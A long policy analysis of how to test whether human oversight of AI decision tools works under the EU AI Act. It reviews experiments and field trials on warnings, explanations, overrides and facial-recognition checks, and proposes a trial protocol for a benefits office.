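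Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, nor did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate or using more cases of violent crime. The only version that clearly changed decisions combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Participants then followed the advice less, but they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. The false-override rate therefore rose without a matching gain in error correction.

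Jurors do not decide bail, so the experiment cannot show how judges would react. A judge might take a warning from her supreme court more seriously than a volunteer would. But she would also see the same text in every report and might stop reading it. The closest evidence on professionals is the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which recruiters and bankers who knew that their AI discriminated followed it as often as colleagues whose AI was fair.

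Laboratory studies of risk scores are also hard to combine. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that they differ in the number and type of predictions they ask for, how they reward participants and who can take part. Rewards can affect results substantially. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi found in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that paying people for accuracy did not make them more responsive to a machine's advice on bail, but paying them to follow the advice did.

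### Explanations

Unlike a general warning, an explanation could show the overseer what is wrong with a particular tool or output. Biermann, Horton and Walter tested this in an online experiment, which Walter (2023) summarises in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the AI Act. Participants received advice from a biased algorithm. More of them recognised the bias when they were given a simple explanation of how the algorithm worked, but their decisions were on average no better.

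Walter concludes that spotting poor advice and correcting it are separate skills, which is plausible for many official tasks. A caseworker may learn that a tool overestimates the risk for large families, but to correct a score of 17 she also has to know whether the right score is 15 or 9.

#### An explanation that hid the bias

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) examined *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have changed the result. Participants played hiring managers and chose between two candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI's recommendation and 20 times alone again. Each candidate had a photo and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. Whenever a man competed with a woman, the AI recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half, regardless of the candidates' scores.

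Some participants also received an explanation, for example that the AI would have chosen candidate B if B's education score had been higher. The explanations sounded reasonable but were misleading, because the AI had based its choice on gender. The researchers' program generated them by finding a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker and presenting it as the reason for the rejection.

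Participants followed the AI in about 70% of decisions between similarly qualified candidates, and the explanations made no significant difference. At the end, only 8 of 294 mentioned any bias in the AI's recommendations, even though it had recommended the same gender in all 14 choices they saw between a man and a woman. More probably noticed, since the question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed "anything about the AI tool".

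The AI's bias also affected participants' choices after they went back to choosing alone. Those who had received no explanations had shifted towards the gender that their AI favoured, while those who had received explanations had shifted away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, but warn that this may only replace one bias with another.

This last result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. It covers only choices between equally qualified candidates, which left 130 participants across four groups, and Kuhl and Bush had expected people to move towards the AI's bias in every group. The low detection rate is better supported. An explanation that mentions only legitimate factors gives an overseer no reason to suspect discrimination, and a provider could produce one without intending to deceive anyone.

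#### An explanation that showed the bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried the opposite approach. Their explanation was a chart showing how strongly an AI was biased against Black or white people and which facts about a person contributed to the bias. Forty-eight US laypeople, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles based on real criminal records. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the chart, in varying order.

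Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. But a participant's accuracy on Black candidates differed from their accuracy on white candidates by an average of 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart. Gaps between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is the number of decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Of 8 decisions, four concern Black candidates and four concern white candidates, so one mistake changes the accuracy for one group by 25 points, compared with about 6 points for 32 decisions. The study counts gaps in either direction as positive, so they do not cancel out when averaged. By chance alone, an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about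 27 points after 8 decisions, 19 after 16 and 14 after 32.

These figures are so close to the reported ones that the study provides almost no evidence of a reduction in bias. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but these figures suggest that they did. Giving every condition 32 decisions would settle whether bias fell.

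The study also reports that participants made better decisions to deny parole when they had the chart. On average, 63% of the people a participant refused with the chart had reoffended, against 45% when participants decided alone. The 45% is odd. Half of all the candidates had reoffended, so a group that is right 60% of the time must refuse more reoffenders than non-reoffenders overall. The average per participant can still fall below half if some refused only one or two of their eight candidates, so the small number of decisions may again be the explanation.

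The recommendations were also designed to be right only half the time, so participants lost nothing by ignoring them. The chart did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI (57% with it, 59% without), and they found the system harder to use with the chart. Showing a tool's bias may still help, but the JRC's professionals had similar information in words and did not use it.

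### The right to adjust the result

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to disregard or override an output. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe their study of how people use this option. In 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. The two estimates were almost identical, and the students knew that both sources were equally accurate on average.

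Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged and 73% of the time when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less. This pattern is harmful because adjustments made without knowing which way an estimate is wrong do the most damage to estimates that were nearly right. Suppose someone moves estimates 10 points up or down at random. An estimate that was 20 points off will then be 10 or 30 points off, which is still 20 on average. One that was only 5 points off will be 5 or 15 points off, so its average error doubles to 10.

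The students had little to base their corrections on, since they saw only a short profile. The child protection screeners in Allegheny County had better evidence than the tool and used a similar freedom to override it to make up for faulty scores. An authority that grants a right to override therefore has to consider what information the official has that the tool lacks. Setting an expected override rate does not replace this assessment, because officials could meet the rate by overriding the wrong cases. Wisconsin's corrections department, for example, predicts that its staff will disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, according to the Loomis judgment.

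Higher uptake may still be worth some bad adjustments if the tool predicts better than the staff and they would otherwise refuse to use it. Sele and Chugunova call this a trade-off and expect the balance to depend on the tool's reliability and the overseer's expertise.

### Officers who check facial recognition matches

Police in London have used a human check under real conditions. *Live facial recognition* scans the faces of people walking past a camera, compares them with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), two researchers observed six trials between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control room with the officers who compared the camera image with the watchlist image and decided whether to send colleagues to stop the person.

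The system produced 46 alerts, of which 42 were suitable for analysis:

| What the officers did | Alerts | What an identity check showed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the match | 16 | No check |
| Accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 | No check |
| Stopped the person | 22 | 8 correct, 14 wrong |

The check spared some people a stop. For example, officers rejected three alerts in which the two faces differed in gender or ethnicity. But nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Officers caught at most 16 of 30 wrong matches, or just over half, assuming all 16 matches they rejected were wrong.

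The true share could be lower, because the officers did not check the identity of anyone they rejected. This is the selective labels problem again, and two incidents show that it matters. In one, officers in the van rejected a match, but colleagues on the street stopped the person anyway and the match proved correct. In the other, officers were concluding that the age difference was too great, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who was wanted.

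Walter cites these trials, as reported in a later publication by Fussey and Murray, as evidence that the police assumed the system was three times as accurate as it was. Officers accepted 26 matches, and only 8 proved correct. But four of the people matched were lost in the crowd, and nobody knows whether those matches were correct. If all four were, the ratio of accepted to correct matches would be about two.

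#### A presumption in favour of stopping people

Officers first rejected a match midway through the third trial, after accepting seven in a row, six of them wrong. From then on they rejected almost half of the matches, and 7 of their 15 later stops were correct. Fussey and Murray saw officers become more confident in their own judgment, though the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed. Practice may have helped, and so may learning that the system was often wrong, since an identity check at the end of every stop gave officers immediate feedback.

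Other features of the trials weakened the human check. Briefings stressed human judgment, but in one an officer also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Control room officers sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding, and each time this led to an attempted stop. In the last trial, officers on the street received the alerts on handheld devices and made the decisive choice themselves at least five times.

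When the officers in the van disagreed, their policy was to stop the person. Fussey and Murray call the general pattern a presumption to intervene. Where it applies, the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification would have the opposite effect, because both people have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

Raising the software's alert threshold might have achieved more than the officers did. The system gave each match a similarity score from 0 to 1 and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. The report lists the scores for the last four trials, in which officers made nine mistaken stops and eight correct ones. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops, but also two of the correct ones. That threshold looks so good partly because we can choose it after seeing the results, and because there were few alerts. But the police could have tested such a change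 on recorded footage without any risk to passers-by.

#### London since the trials

The false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests linked to the technology between September 2024 and September 2025. The system wrongly flagged ten people in that period. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

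If officers recognised those four alerts as wrong, they caught 40% of the errors, but ten cases are too few to say whether checking has improved, or to say much about discrimination. Eight of the ten people were Black, which the force calls statistically insignificant in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Fewer innocent people face a stop mainly because the system makes far fewer mistakes. Even if officers had stopped all ten people, they would have made fewer mistaken stops in a year than Fussey and Murray saw in six trials.

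For the remaining few, the check can still fail. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown several identity documents. In an article on its victory in a judicial review of the technology, the Metropolitan Police stresses that trained officers assess each alert. But the UK's data protection authority found that the force does not refresh that training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

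### Deciding before seeing the advice

If an official sees the software's score first, it may shape how she reads the rest of the file. An authority could therefore require her to record a provisional decision before she sees the score. Comparing her provisional and final decisions would also show how often the score changed her mind and in which direction.

The evidence for having people assess a case before they see the machine's output is indirect. In the main version of Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment on the Wisconsin warnings, participants decided first without the machine's prediction and then again with it. Another version left out the first step. The warnings had no effect on bail decisions in either version, but this does not show whether deciding first leads to better decisions. In the Colorado child protection trial, every team heard the whole allegation before looking up the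 score, so the trial cannot show whether that order contributed to the good results.

Deciding before seeing the tool's recommendation would probably make officials stick more to their own view, which helps only if that view is worth keeping. The Allegheny screeners' views often were. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did more harm than good when they overrode the tool, so holding more firmly to their first impression could have made their decisions worse. Officials who have used a tool for years may also reproduce its patterns in their first decision, as hiring managers did after only 20 recommendations in the experiment by Kuhl and Bush.

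*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes a related safeguard, a system that gives advice only when it is likely to improve the person's decision. In Dane County, even the best rule for when to give advice would have helped the judge only slightly.

### Written reasons

Loomis also requires judges to explain which factors other than the COMPAS score independently support the sentence. Loomis's own case shows how easily a judge can comply. When ruling out probation, the sentencing judge mentioned that the risk tools suggested an "extremely high risk". At a later hearing, he said he would have imposed the same sentence without them because of the crime and Loomis's record, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people can seldom tell how they would have decided without information they have already read. Most defendants with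 a high score also have a record that a judge can cite as independent support.

One member of the court argued in a separate opinion that judges should also have to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. An appeal court could then review that discussion. But judges would need knowledge that the Supreme Court itself lacked. By her account, the judges repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, after the court had refused to hear from Northpointe.

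Many authorities ask officials for reasons only when they override the tool. This makes agreement easier, so it should reduce good and bad overrides alike. That can help in an office whose overrides add more errors than they remove, but it would let more errors through in an office that already overrides too little. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, including those where the official agreed, would avoid favouring agreement.

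Kentucky's bail reform comes closest to a field test of a duty to give reasons. But the same law also introduced the lenient recommendations, so nobody can say how much the duty contributed to the rise in releases without cash bail.

### Feedback on past decisions

Feedback has the best laboratory results. In the experiment that Walter summarises, people who learned how their past decisions had turned out made better decisions and were better at recognising the algorithm's bias. Engel and Grgić-Hlača, however, found that feedback combined with payment for correct answers had only a small effect, barely distinguishable from chance, and that adding strong warnings produced the harmful effect described above.

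The difference may be that a consistent bias in an algorithm repeats from case to case, so a person can discover it and correct for it. Whether a particular defendant will reoffend, by contrast, depends on much that nobody can see, and knowing one outcome does little to help predict the next. Walter expects feedback to work in stable conditions, where the algorithm, the task, the data and the person stay the same. After a software update, what an official has learned could be wrong.

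Courts face a further difficulty because of the selective labels problem. A bail judge would get feedback only on the people she released, which could teach her to detain more. In the mid-Atlantic city, weaker judges became harsher but no more accurate after hearing a shocking case. Summaries would probably be safer than news of single cases. The judge could be told, for example, that 88 of the last 100 people she released with a score of 4 returned to court and committed no crime. Feedback is easier in benefits offices, where a second reviewer can check both approvals and refusals.

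### How strong the support is

In all the human checks with some support from real work, the official could compare the AI's output with something else. London's officers had two photographs, and their checks removed some false matches, though at best about half. Unemployment officials in Colorado could compare the AI's draft questions with the claim, and specialists in the Home Office pilot could compare summaries with interview transcripts. None of these checks was tested against a randomised group without it, so their exact benefit is uncertain, but professionals carried them out and did catch or improve something.

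The evidence for feedback comes only from the laboratory and is mixed. Warnings have done poorly in laboratory tests, as has merely allowing people to adjust the AI's output. Explanations have not yet convincingly improved decisions. A field trial in Pakistan tested targeted training for judges. Those who received it used their AI assistant far more, but the trial did not measure whether they caught more of its mistakes.

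The case for having officials decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and for having them give written reasons, rests on argument so far. The trials in Dane County, Colorado and Pakistan and the experiments on warnings and explanations did not isolate the effect of either safeguard on the quality of decisions. An authority could easily test either one by introducing it in half of its teams, chosen at random, and having a second reviewer check a sample of files from each half.

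## Could this evidence test the AI Act's oversight provisions?

Researchers could test most of the Act's oversight duties if they first restated them as predictions. For example, to check whether a provider has "enabled" a judge to interpret a score, they have to decide what a judge with that ability would do differently. The table gives predictions for the five abilities in Article 14 and for the deployer's duty in Article 26(2).

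| Duty | Claim that data could refute | Measure | Result that would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system's limits, Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers notice when the tool malfunctions | Run a batch of test files through the tool with faulty data and see who reports a problem | Most overseers who handle the batch report nothing |
| Awareness of automation bias, 14(4)(b) | The provider's measures make overseers less likely to accept wrong outputs | Give the measures to a random half of the staff and compare both halves on files with and without seeded errors | Staff with the measures accept just as many wrong outputs, or reject so many more right ones that total errors rise |
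| Correct interpretation, 14(4)(c) | Overseers know what a score means | Ask how many of 100 released defendants with a score of 5 miss court, and compare the answers with the records | The typical answer is more than 10 away from the recorded number |
| Ability to override, 14(4)(d) | Overseers who disagree with an output can act on it | Drop the extra form or the supervisor's approval in a random half of the teams | Overrides of wrong outputs rise clearly in those teams |
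| Ability to stop, 14(4)(e) | The office can stop using the tool and keep working | Hold an unannounced drill | Nobody knows who may stop the tool, or urgent cases wait |
| Competence and authority, 26(2) | In normal work, staff correct more errors than they add | Measure the error-correction rate h and the false-override rate f with disguised test files at the usual caseload | With a tool error rate of e, h·e is smaller than f·(1−e) |

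The thresholds for failure are examples, because the Act contains none. Anyone running a test should set the thresholds before seeing any data, because almost any result can look acceptable if they choose the standard afterwards.

Allegheny's call screeners made up for many wrong scores but probably never noticed the software fault behind them, so they might have met the competence standard while failing the malfunction standard. An inspector who looked only at their decisions would have left the fault in place.

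The question about 100 defendants shows whether a judge misunderstood the tool or disagreed with it. A judge who answers correctly but still releases someone with a high score has understood the tool and given weight to something else, as Virginia's judges probably did with young defendants.

Some evidence already exists on awareness of automation bias. The Wisconsin warnings and the Joint Research Centre's notice about a discriminatory AI both had little effect on decisions, so a provider that relies on a written notice will probably fail to counter the bias.

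Stopping a risk-scoring system means no longer consulting its scores. VDE, a German engineering association, lists suspending use as one of the deployer's tasks when risks or malfunctions arise. When an outage hid some risk scores from Colorado's child protection teams, they kept deciding cases. Working this way might be harder for an office whose staff have never worked without the tool.

A failed test does not always show who is responsible. A caseworker may misread a score because the screen is confusing or because she was not trained. Testing the same tool in several offices would help identify the cause. If staff misread the score in every office, the product is the more likely cause, but if they misread it in only one, the cause is probably in that office.

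### From checklists to experiments

Cost partly determines how much of this a regulator can demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests from checklists to experiments. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer knows about over-reliance, has had adequate training and has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

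Checklists are cheap, and auditors already use them for other products. But one could keep adding items, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift she may work, and Langer and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how often to repeat the checks. A checklist can also be complete and still miss an important problem. Polish job centres, for example, could have ticked the box for authority to override, although some managers forbade advisers to use that authority.

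Experiments show whether oversight works, at least for the people and tasks studied. But they require staff who can design and interpret them, and the results may not carry over from a benefits office to an asylum authority. A software update or a change of personnel may require a new test. Some questions, such as which kind of explanation helps most, usually take several studies to answer. A small software company could struggle to afford this testing.

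Testing the oversight provisions requires someone to decide what counts as a right answer. A system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and it is hard to measure whether the person overseeing a system understands its limits. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a provider can always describe what it built as the best option available.

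They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money but could miss offices that have good paperwork and poor oversight. A regulator could instead test some offices chosen at random, and always test tools that affect very large numbers of people.

There are also cheaper ways to collect evidence from people at work. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system's output, whether their organisation encourages them to challenge it, and whether they have enough time. It also proposes "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated anomalies inserted into normal work. These would produce figures all year without a separate study, though staff may learn to recognise them, as some baggage screeners learned to recognise artificial guns.

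When an office handles too many cases to check them all, the EDPS suggests reviewing a sample that draws more heavily on the riskiest or most doubtful groups. The reviewers then have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of errors. If they check one in five doubtful decisions and one in fifty routine ones, each error they find represents about five errors among doubtful decisions or about fifty among routine ones.

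#### Walter's proposal to make trials compulsory

Walter argued in The Parliament Magazine that the draft Act was based on the assumption that human oversight works. Walter wanted lawmakers to acknowledge that oversight sometimes cannot succeed and to require randomised trials as part of the *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Walter also argued that nobody should use a system in its existing form if it showed biases that overseers could not prevent. The final Act does not require such trials.

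The proposal would reveal bad oversight before it affected anyone, but at that stage the provider may have no court or benefits office to test in. It could hire caseworkers to review test files. This would measure their error-correction and false-override rates for mistakes of fact, but not how they behave with a full caseload and a real claimant. Trials of real outcomes are slower and may still be inconclusive, as Dane County's was after about two and a half years.

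Banning systems that fail could make decisions worse, because staff who add their own errors to those of a tool may still make fewer mistakes with it than without it. Similarly, decisions made with a tool that passes on some discrimination may still be less discriminatory than the officials' earlier decisions. A trial for Walter's purpose would therefore need a comparison group of officials who work without the tool.

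### Awareness of a bias, without its causes

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier explain why the duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce it. Psychologists trace the bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability and screen design. Apart from the screen and the instructions, the office using the system controls most of these. A lighter caseload, for example, might reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

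Laux and Ruschemeier try to close part of this gap by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. They argue that if lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) should include awareness of it, and deployers should have to act on the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could object that Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

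The Act also names over-reliance on a tool but not the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider who wants to be safe under Article 14 could display a warning beside every output that it may be wrong, and so lead staff to overrule the tool too often. This would harm the agency and the people it wrongly refuses. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's wording may reflect a deliberate preference for human autonomy, even if that means some human error. A test of awareness measures should still count both mistakes, because a claimant who wrongly loses her benefit is no better off if the mistake was a person's.

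#### Why one case proves so little

Lawsuits usually concern one decision or a few, and a single decision can rarely show automation bias. Suppose careful officials miss 40% of a tool's errors and officials who defer to it miss 80%. A deferential official is then only twice as likely as a careful one to miss a given error, but about 170 times as likely to miss exactly nine errors out of ten (2⁹ × ⅓).

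A refused asylum seeker might be able to prove that a caseworker overlooked a mistake in an AI summary. But showing that the caseworker habitually relied on such summaries would require records of many other people's cases, which the authority holds. Individual complaints are therefore a poor substitute for regular testing.

Laux and Ruschemeier think that restaging an office's work as an experiment after the event would probably cost too much, and that standardised tests for automation bias may never become good enough for court. They expect judges to rely on psychologists who review the conditions under which staff worked. A psychologist might, for example, check time stamps to see whether a caseworker accepted a long summary within seconds. But a quick acceptance would be ambiguous if the caseworker had read the transcript the day before.

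Testing oversight is harder still in courts, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong. Testers can partly avoid this problem by planting mistakes that no lawyer would dispute, such as a precedent that does not exist, but they cannot use this method to test whether judges catch a sentence that is merely too harsh.

#### Standards that follow the research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as the evidence changed. They write that the "gold standard" could be an empirical test of every oversight arrangement, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the expense. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist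 of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

Such a clause would have some effect today, since a provider could hardly cite the research to justify a warning alone. It would offer less guidance on what to do instead, because the evidence for most other safeguards is limited or mixed. Companies would also argue about which studies count. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to examine the experts' credentials closely and to give more weight to research independent of industry.

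The same neglect of automation bias affects which tools need oversight at all. Article 6(3), for example, exempts software that detects deviations from earlier decisions without influencing the human assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that they should first have to check their safeguards against automation bias. Records of changes could also be used to test a provider's claim that its software doesn't influence the assessment. If judges regularly altered finished assessments after an alert without reopening the file, the software would be influencing them.

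### Where test results could enter the law

The Act already offers several places for evidence on oversight, but most of them can work with evidence about the software alone.

| Route | Who acts | System alone, or person and system together? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in risk management (Article 9) | Provider | The wording covers both, but a provider may test mainly the system |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Usually the provider itself | Documents on both, with no explicit duty to test people |
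| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | European standards bodies and the Commission | Depends on the standard |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26) | Provider builds them in, deployer keeps them | System alone, unless the log also records the official's decision |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | Describes both together but tests neither |
| Regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | Provider and national authority | Either; both if officials take part |
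| Testing in real-world conditions (Article 60) | Provider, often with a deployer | Both together, if officials use the output as intended |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider, with data from deployers | System alone, unless deployers share what officials decided |

Article 9 may be the most useful of these. It requires providers to test high-risk systems before they reach the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. A provider who measured only the accuracy of its risk score would not have tested whether anyone can oversee the system.

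For most tools used in courts, benefits offices and asylum authorities, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed, but a well-argued description could satisfy this requirement.

#### What the standards will ask for

Much therefore depends on *harmonised standards*, technical standards that the Commission requests and cites in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission announced the first citation under the AI Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the presumption covers Article 17,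 so following EN 18286 doesn't show whether people can oversee the product.

The German standards body DIN published a draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026, and the comment period in Germany ended on 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists in its contents a clause called "Testing for automation bias", which goes further than the wording of Article 14. But that clause shares a single page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it can hardly set out a detailed method. Remote biometric identification has more than two pages, with separate clauses on reviewers' independence and competence.

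Providers who want the presumption will have to test their products with people like the intended users if that clause requires such results. If a review of the screen design is enough, the presumption could apply to products that no caseworker has ever tried.

The draft has clauses on overload and on measures for deployers to carry out. But *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft's main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits office that buys a finished product is at most a secondary reader. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the same imbalance in the Act itself.

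Related standards are also unfinished. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date for the draft on risk management, which would support testing under Article 9. The draft on logging went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). There is still time to add better tests before the duties start in December 2027, though outsiders may find the work hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

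#### Evidence from the deployer

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also include the identity of the people who verified a match. For other systems, the Act does not expressly require a record of whether the official followed the output, so a log may contain the tool's score but not what the judge did with it. Six months is also too short to measure many outcomes, such as reoffending within two years, so a court that wants to learn from its logs will have to keep them longer.

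Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most kinds of high-risk system, and to describe how they will implement human oversight. A statement such as "A caseworker reviews every output" might be true without providing any information about errors. But the body must notify the regulator of the results, which gives the regulator a written description of the planned oversight that it can later compare with what staff do.

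#### Sandboxes and real-world tests

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a provider develop and test a system under the guidance of a national authority. Each member state must have access to a working one by August 2027, only four months before the high-risk duties begin. A sandbox could let caseworkers try a tool on old files, as Colorado's unemployment office did with its AI drafts, and could give the authority first-hand evidence on Article 14. But participation is voluntary, and a provider could use the time to improve its model without involving any of the officials who would use it.

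Article 60 allows providers to test listed high-risk systems in real conditions before they reach the market. This is the closest the Act comes to a field trial, but its safeguards limit what researchers can do. A test may last six months and can be extended once for another six, while the Colorado child protection trial took about 16 months and Dane County's took longer. The provider generally needs participants' informed consent, and claimants who refuse may differ from those who agree.

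In law enforcement, a provider may test a system without consent if asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people in it. A bail trial in which someone might be jailed because of the tool's advice would be unlikely to meet that condition. Long trials are therefore more realistic once a system is lawfully in use, when Article 60 no longer applies. The authority could then vary which officials see the output, if national law and data protection law allow it.

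Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting data on a system's performance throughout its life, including after the sale, and to check that it still meets the requirements, including the one on oversight. This check matters after every major update, because overrides that used to improve decisions can start to make them worse. However, providers depend on deployers for much of this data, and the duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities, so a police force may be the only body able to tell whether its officers catch a tool's mistakes.

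None of these routes expressly requires a court or agency to measure how many errors its own staff correct. The court or agency must assign competent people and monitor the system, but it can do both without planting errors or comparing decisions.

### Does Article 14 promise a result?

A provider could object that most of these tests require more than the law does. Article 14 requires the provider to "enable" overseers, not to ensure that they succeed, and requires only that oversight "aim" to prevent or minimise risks. On this reading, a provider who supplies clear instructions and a working override button has complied, regardless of what the caseworker does with them.

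The objection is right that one overlooked mistake does not prove a breach, and even a poor record in an overworked office may be the office's fault. But Laux and Ruschemeier argue that results still matter. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so in their view effectiveness is the legal standard, and the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieve anything.

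Even if the law requires only that people be able to oversee a tool, that ability can be tested. Similarly, a car manufacturer has to show that an ordinary driver can stop the car, though not that every driver will brake in time. If trained caseworkers with plenty of time cannot tell a tool's wrong outputs from its right ones, the provider has not enabled them to oversee it, however good the manual is.

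This suggests testing the provider's and the deployer's duties separately. The provider's test would use trained staff with enough time. The deployer's test would hide similar files among normal work. If staff catch 80% of the errors in the first test and 40% in the second, the product allows oversight but working conditions prevent much of it, which is a matter for Article 26. If they catch 40% in both, more time will not help, and the product, the training or the task needs to change.

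Neither article sets a required rate, and a court would probably hesitate to invent one. It could more easily hold, as a minimum, that people whose overrides are no better than chance lack the ability to oversee the tool in any useful sense. Above that minimum, the word "proportionate" in Article 14 allows a stricter standard for asylum cases than for parking permit decisions.

Good results would also leave some legal questions open. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under the GDPR when provider and deployer have met their oversight duties, because under the SCHUFA judgment it matters how strongly the final decision depends on an automated score. If a benefits tool were right 98% of the time and staff overrode only the 2% it got wrong, their oversight would be perfect, but a claimant could still argue that the software had decided nearly every case.

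## How would a test in a real court or benefits office be run?

A benefits office is the easiest place to start because its decisions are easier to check than a court's. The protocol below is an illustration that no one has run, and a real office would use its own numbers.

Suppose an AI tool reads claims for housing benefit and recommends granting or refusing each one, and about 10% of its recommendations are wrong. Officials currently see the recommendation as soon as they open the file. The office wants to know whether officials would catch more mistakes if they had to record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.

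### Stage one: closed files

Two experienced reviewers decide each closed file independently, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the original decision. If they disagree, a third reviewer joins them, and if the three still cannot agree, the file is dropped from the main test. The results therefore apply only to claims with a clear answer. For disputed files, the office could have reviewers compare two officials' work side by side, as in the Colorado unemployment trial. Magesh and colleagues chose that method partly because it didn't require them to define good work in advance.

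The office then prepares ten sets of 200 files. In each set, the tool's recommendation is right in 180 files and wrong in 20. About half of the wrong ones are the tool's own mistakes. The rest are rare but serious kinds of error added on purpose, such as a summary that leaves out a letter from the landlord. The letter stays in the file, so an official who reads the file can find it.

A computer assigns 30 working officials at random to three groups of ten:

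- The first group follows the current procedure.
- The second records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.
- The third works without AI.

Each set goes to one official in every group, so no group gets easier files. No official receives a claim they have handled before. The office sets a daily quota that matches normal work, because officials with unlimited time would probably catch more errors than usual. It should also recruit a few spare participants, since one of the eight adjudicators in Colorado was promoted midway and never finished.

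No claimant can lose money if an official misses an error, because the office has already decided every claim.

#### What counts as passing

Greiner directs the Harvard laboratory that evaluated Dane County's risk scores. In *The New Legal Empiricism & Its Application to Access-to-Justice Inquiries* (2019), he recommends that researchers register their methods before they start, have no financial interest in the result, and keep value judgments apart from findings. In this test, the office would decide how many wrong refusals are tolerable, and outside researchers would count how many occur.

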